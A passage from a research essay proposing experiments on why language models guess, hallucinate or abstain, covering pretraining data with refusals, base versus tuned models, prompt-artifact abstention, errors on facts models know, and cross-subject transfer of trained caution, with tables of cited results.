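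The statistical view predicts that each base model will reproduce the pattern of abstentions in its training data. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a transformer can't distinguish a missing fact from a rare one, even the model trained on well-placed abstentions should abstain in the wrong places. To test the scoring view, researchers would then train all three models with an accuracy reward and check whether they still abstain.

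*It's All Training* describes text of the second kind. In a fifth of its question-and-answer material for memorising facts, the intended answer is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because its designers expected a model trained only on confident answers to answer every question. In a controlled comparison, they retrained a 600-million-parameter model without the written reasoning, including its marks for certainty and doubt, but kept the questions, answers and number of tokens the same. The model's score on TruthfulQA fell by 9.1 points, while its recall of facts hardly changed. A similar comparison that removed the refusals would be close to the experiment proposed here.

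Experiments that vary only the pretraining data are feasible with models of several billion parameters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The differences in the models' behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The study wasn't about abstention, but it shows that later tuning needn't erase what a model learns in pretraining.

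Another experiment is to change the training objective. *I Don't Know* (2024) added a special token for uncertainty to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to assign it probability when it would otherwise make a mistake. If that works, it shows that next-token prediction can be improved on, but not how ordinary next-token prediction would perform with better text.

The most likely confound is a difference in names between the people nobody can identify and the rest. If the first group has odder names, a model can learn to abstain on odd names. Drawing all the names from one list and assigning them at random would prevent this.

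### Base and tuned models in one format

The fourth experiment compares models from successive stages of training on the same questions in the same format. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model completes the next answer in a few words. In one round the model must give an answer, and in another some of the examples are answered "I don't know", so it can abstain.

One experiment would compare base and tuned models both when they must answer every question and when they can abstain. Requiring answers prevents a base model from avoiding mistakes by not answering. If the tuned model makes more mistakes under that condition, tuning has damaged its knowledge or recall. If the two make about as many mistakes when they must answer, but the tuned model makes more when it can abstain, tuning has made it more likely to guess. The comparison would help to explain why Tülu models invented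 more sources after tuning and yet, in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, became better at declining unanswerable questions.

Offering models an option to abstain can confound an experiment, because they may choose it simply because it is there. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" as a possible answer to logic problems led models to choose it even when the problem had an answer. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" had almost as large an effect. Models chose "Triangular" on more than 30 per cent of the problems in one set and 14 to 21 per cent in another.

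Researchers could run a third round with a meaningless option and see how often each model picks it. But they shouldn't subtract all of those choices, because some may be abstentions. One model that chose a random word apparently used the word to abstain, writing, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

### Wrong answers when the model knows the facts

Forcing a model to answer does not show whether its mistakes come from missing facts or from failing to use facts it has. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests this by setting reasoning against the associations that models pick up in pretraining. The study paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and used Gemini to write, for each pair, a description that fitted both and a fact that ruled one out. The model being tested then had to choose between the two names. In one illustration, the description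 is of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, and the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that follows the usual association will choose Einstein.

The researchers also asked a separate question about the deciding fact for each scientist. They tested four models on 2,925 pairs without access to search, running each model with less and with more reasoning.

| Model | Wrong, less reasoning | Wrong, more reasoning | Share of errors where the model knew both facts |
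|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61%, then 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55%, then 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78%, then 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58%, then 53% |

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight set-ups made no mistakes, and the worst error rate was 3.4 per cent. So the models could compare two profiles well enough. Without the profiles, they failed to retrieve the right fact while choosing, even though they could often state it when asked directly. Gemini's low error rate calls for some caution because Gemini helped write the questions. A model can also answer a separate question correctly by luck, which would make it appear to know a fact it doesn't.

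The researchers attribute the errors to common associations in the training text, and suggest that links between a person and a particular award, field or institution matter more than fame. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they couldn't count how often those links appeared.

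A second set of 500 questions included the deciding information in the prompt. An example of this type asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance is short enough to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

The models had no option to abstain, so the study can't show whether scoring makes them guess. But many of their errors involved facts they could recall, so a singleton rate can't account for every false answer. Penalties might not easily fix such errors either, since methods that read Llama 3.1 8B's internal state separated its right answers from its wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66 on the scientist questions. Researchers running the first and fourth experiments should therefore test each fact on its own beforehand and report errors on known and unknown facts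 separately.

### Caution learned in one subject

The last experiment uses the same reward to train copies of one model to abstain, each in a different subject. It then tests every copy in all the subjects, on questions the original model could answer and ones it couldn't. If guessing is a general habit learned from scoring, training a copy to abstain on history questions should also reduce its wrong answers in medicine without losing many right ones.

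Wei and colleagues' results on school maths show why the answerable questions are needed. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B got 83.0 per cent of the problems right. After fine-tuning to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed, it abstained on 91.3 per cent of the maths problems and got 2.4 per cent right. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3 to 6.4 per cent, so counting only those would make the fine-tuning appear to have transferred successfully to maths. The copy trained with an error penalty abstained on 2.7 per cent of the problems and got 84.6 per cent right.

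Gao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on general questions and tested it on biomedical ones.

| Training on general questions | Biomedical: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy reward | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Error penalty | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Abstention rewarded only when every attempt fails | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

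Caution carried over, and the abstentions were more selective than random ones. If the model trained on accuracy had abstained at random on 57 per cent of the questions, it would have kept about 28 right answers per 100, whereas the model trained with the penalty kept 39. The last row shows Gao and colleagues' own method, which lost far fewer right answers.

Other studies find that the benefit varies. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), training made a small Qwen model decline more unanswerable questions in most of eight subject areas, and its accuracy on answerable ones changed little. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that read retrieved passages, reports that how well the training transferred depended on the question sets used for training and testing.

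Those differences may come less from the subjects than from the kinds of error models make on them. When Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about names it had only weak associations with, it refused just 28 per cent of the questions it had got wrong because of a strong but misleading association. A test about celebrities will contain more of those misleading associations than one about obscure villages. If a model learned to refuse questions about villages but still gave wrong answers about celebrities, the cause might be the different kinds of error rather than the change of subject. Each subject's test should therefore contain the same mix of errors.
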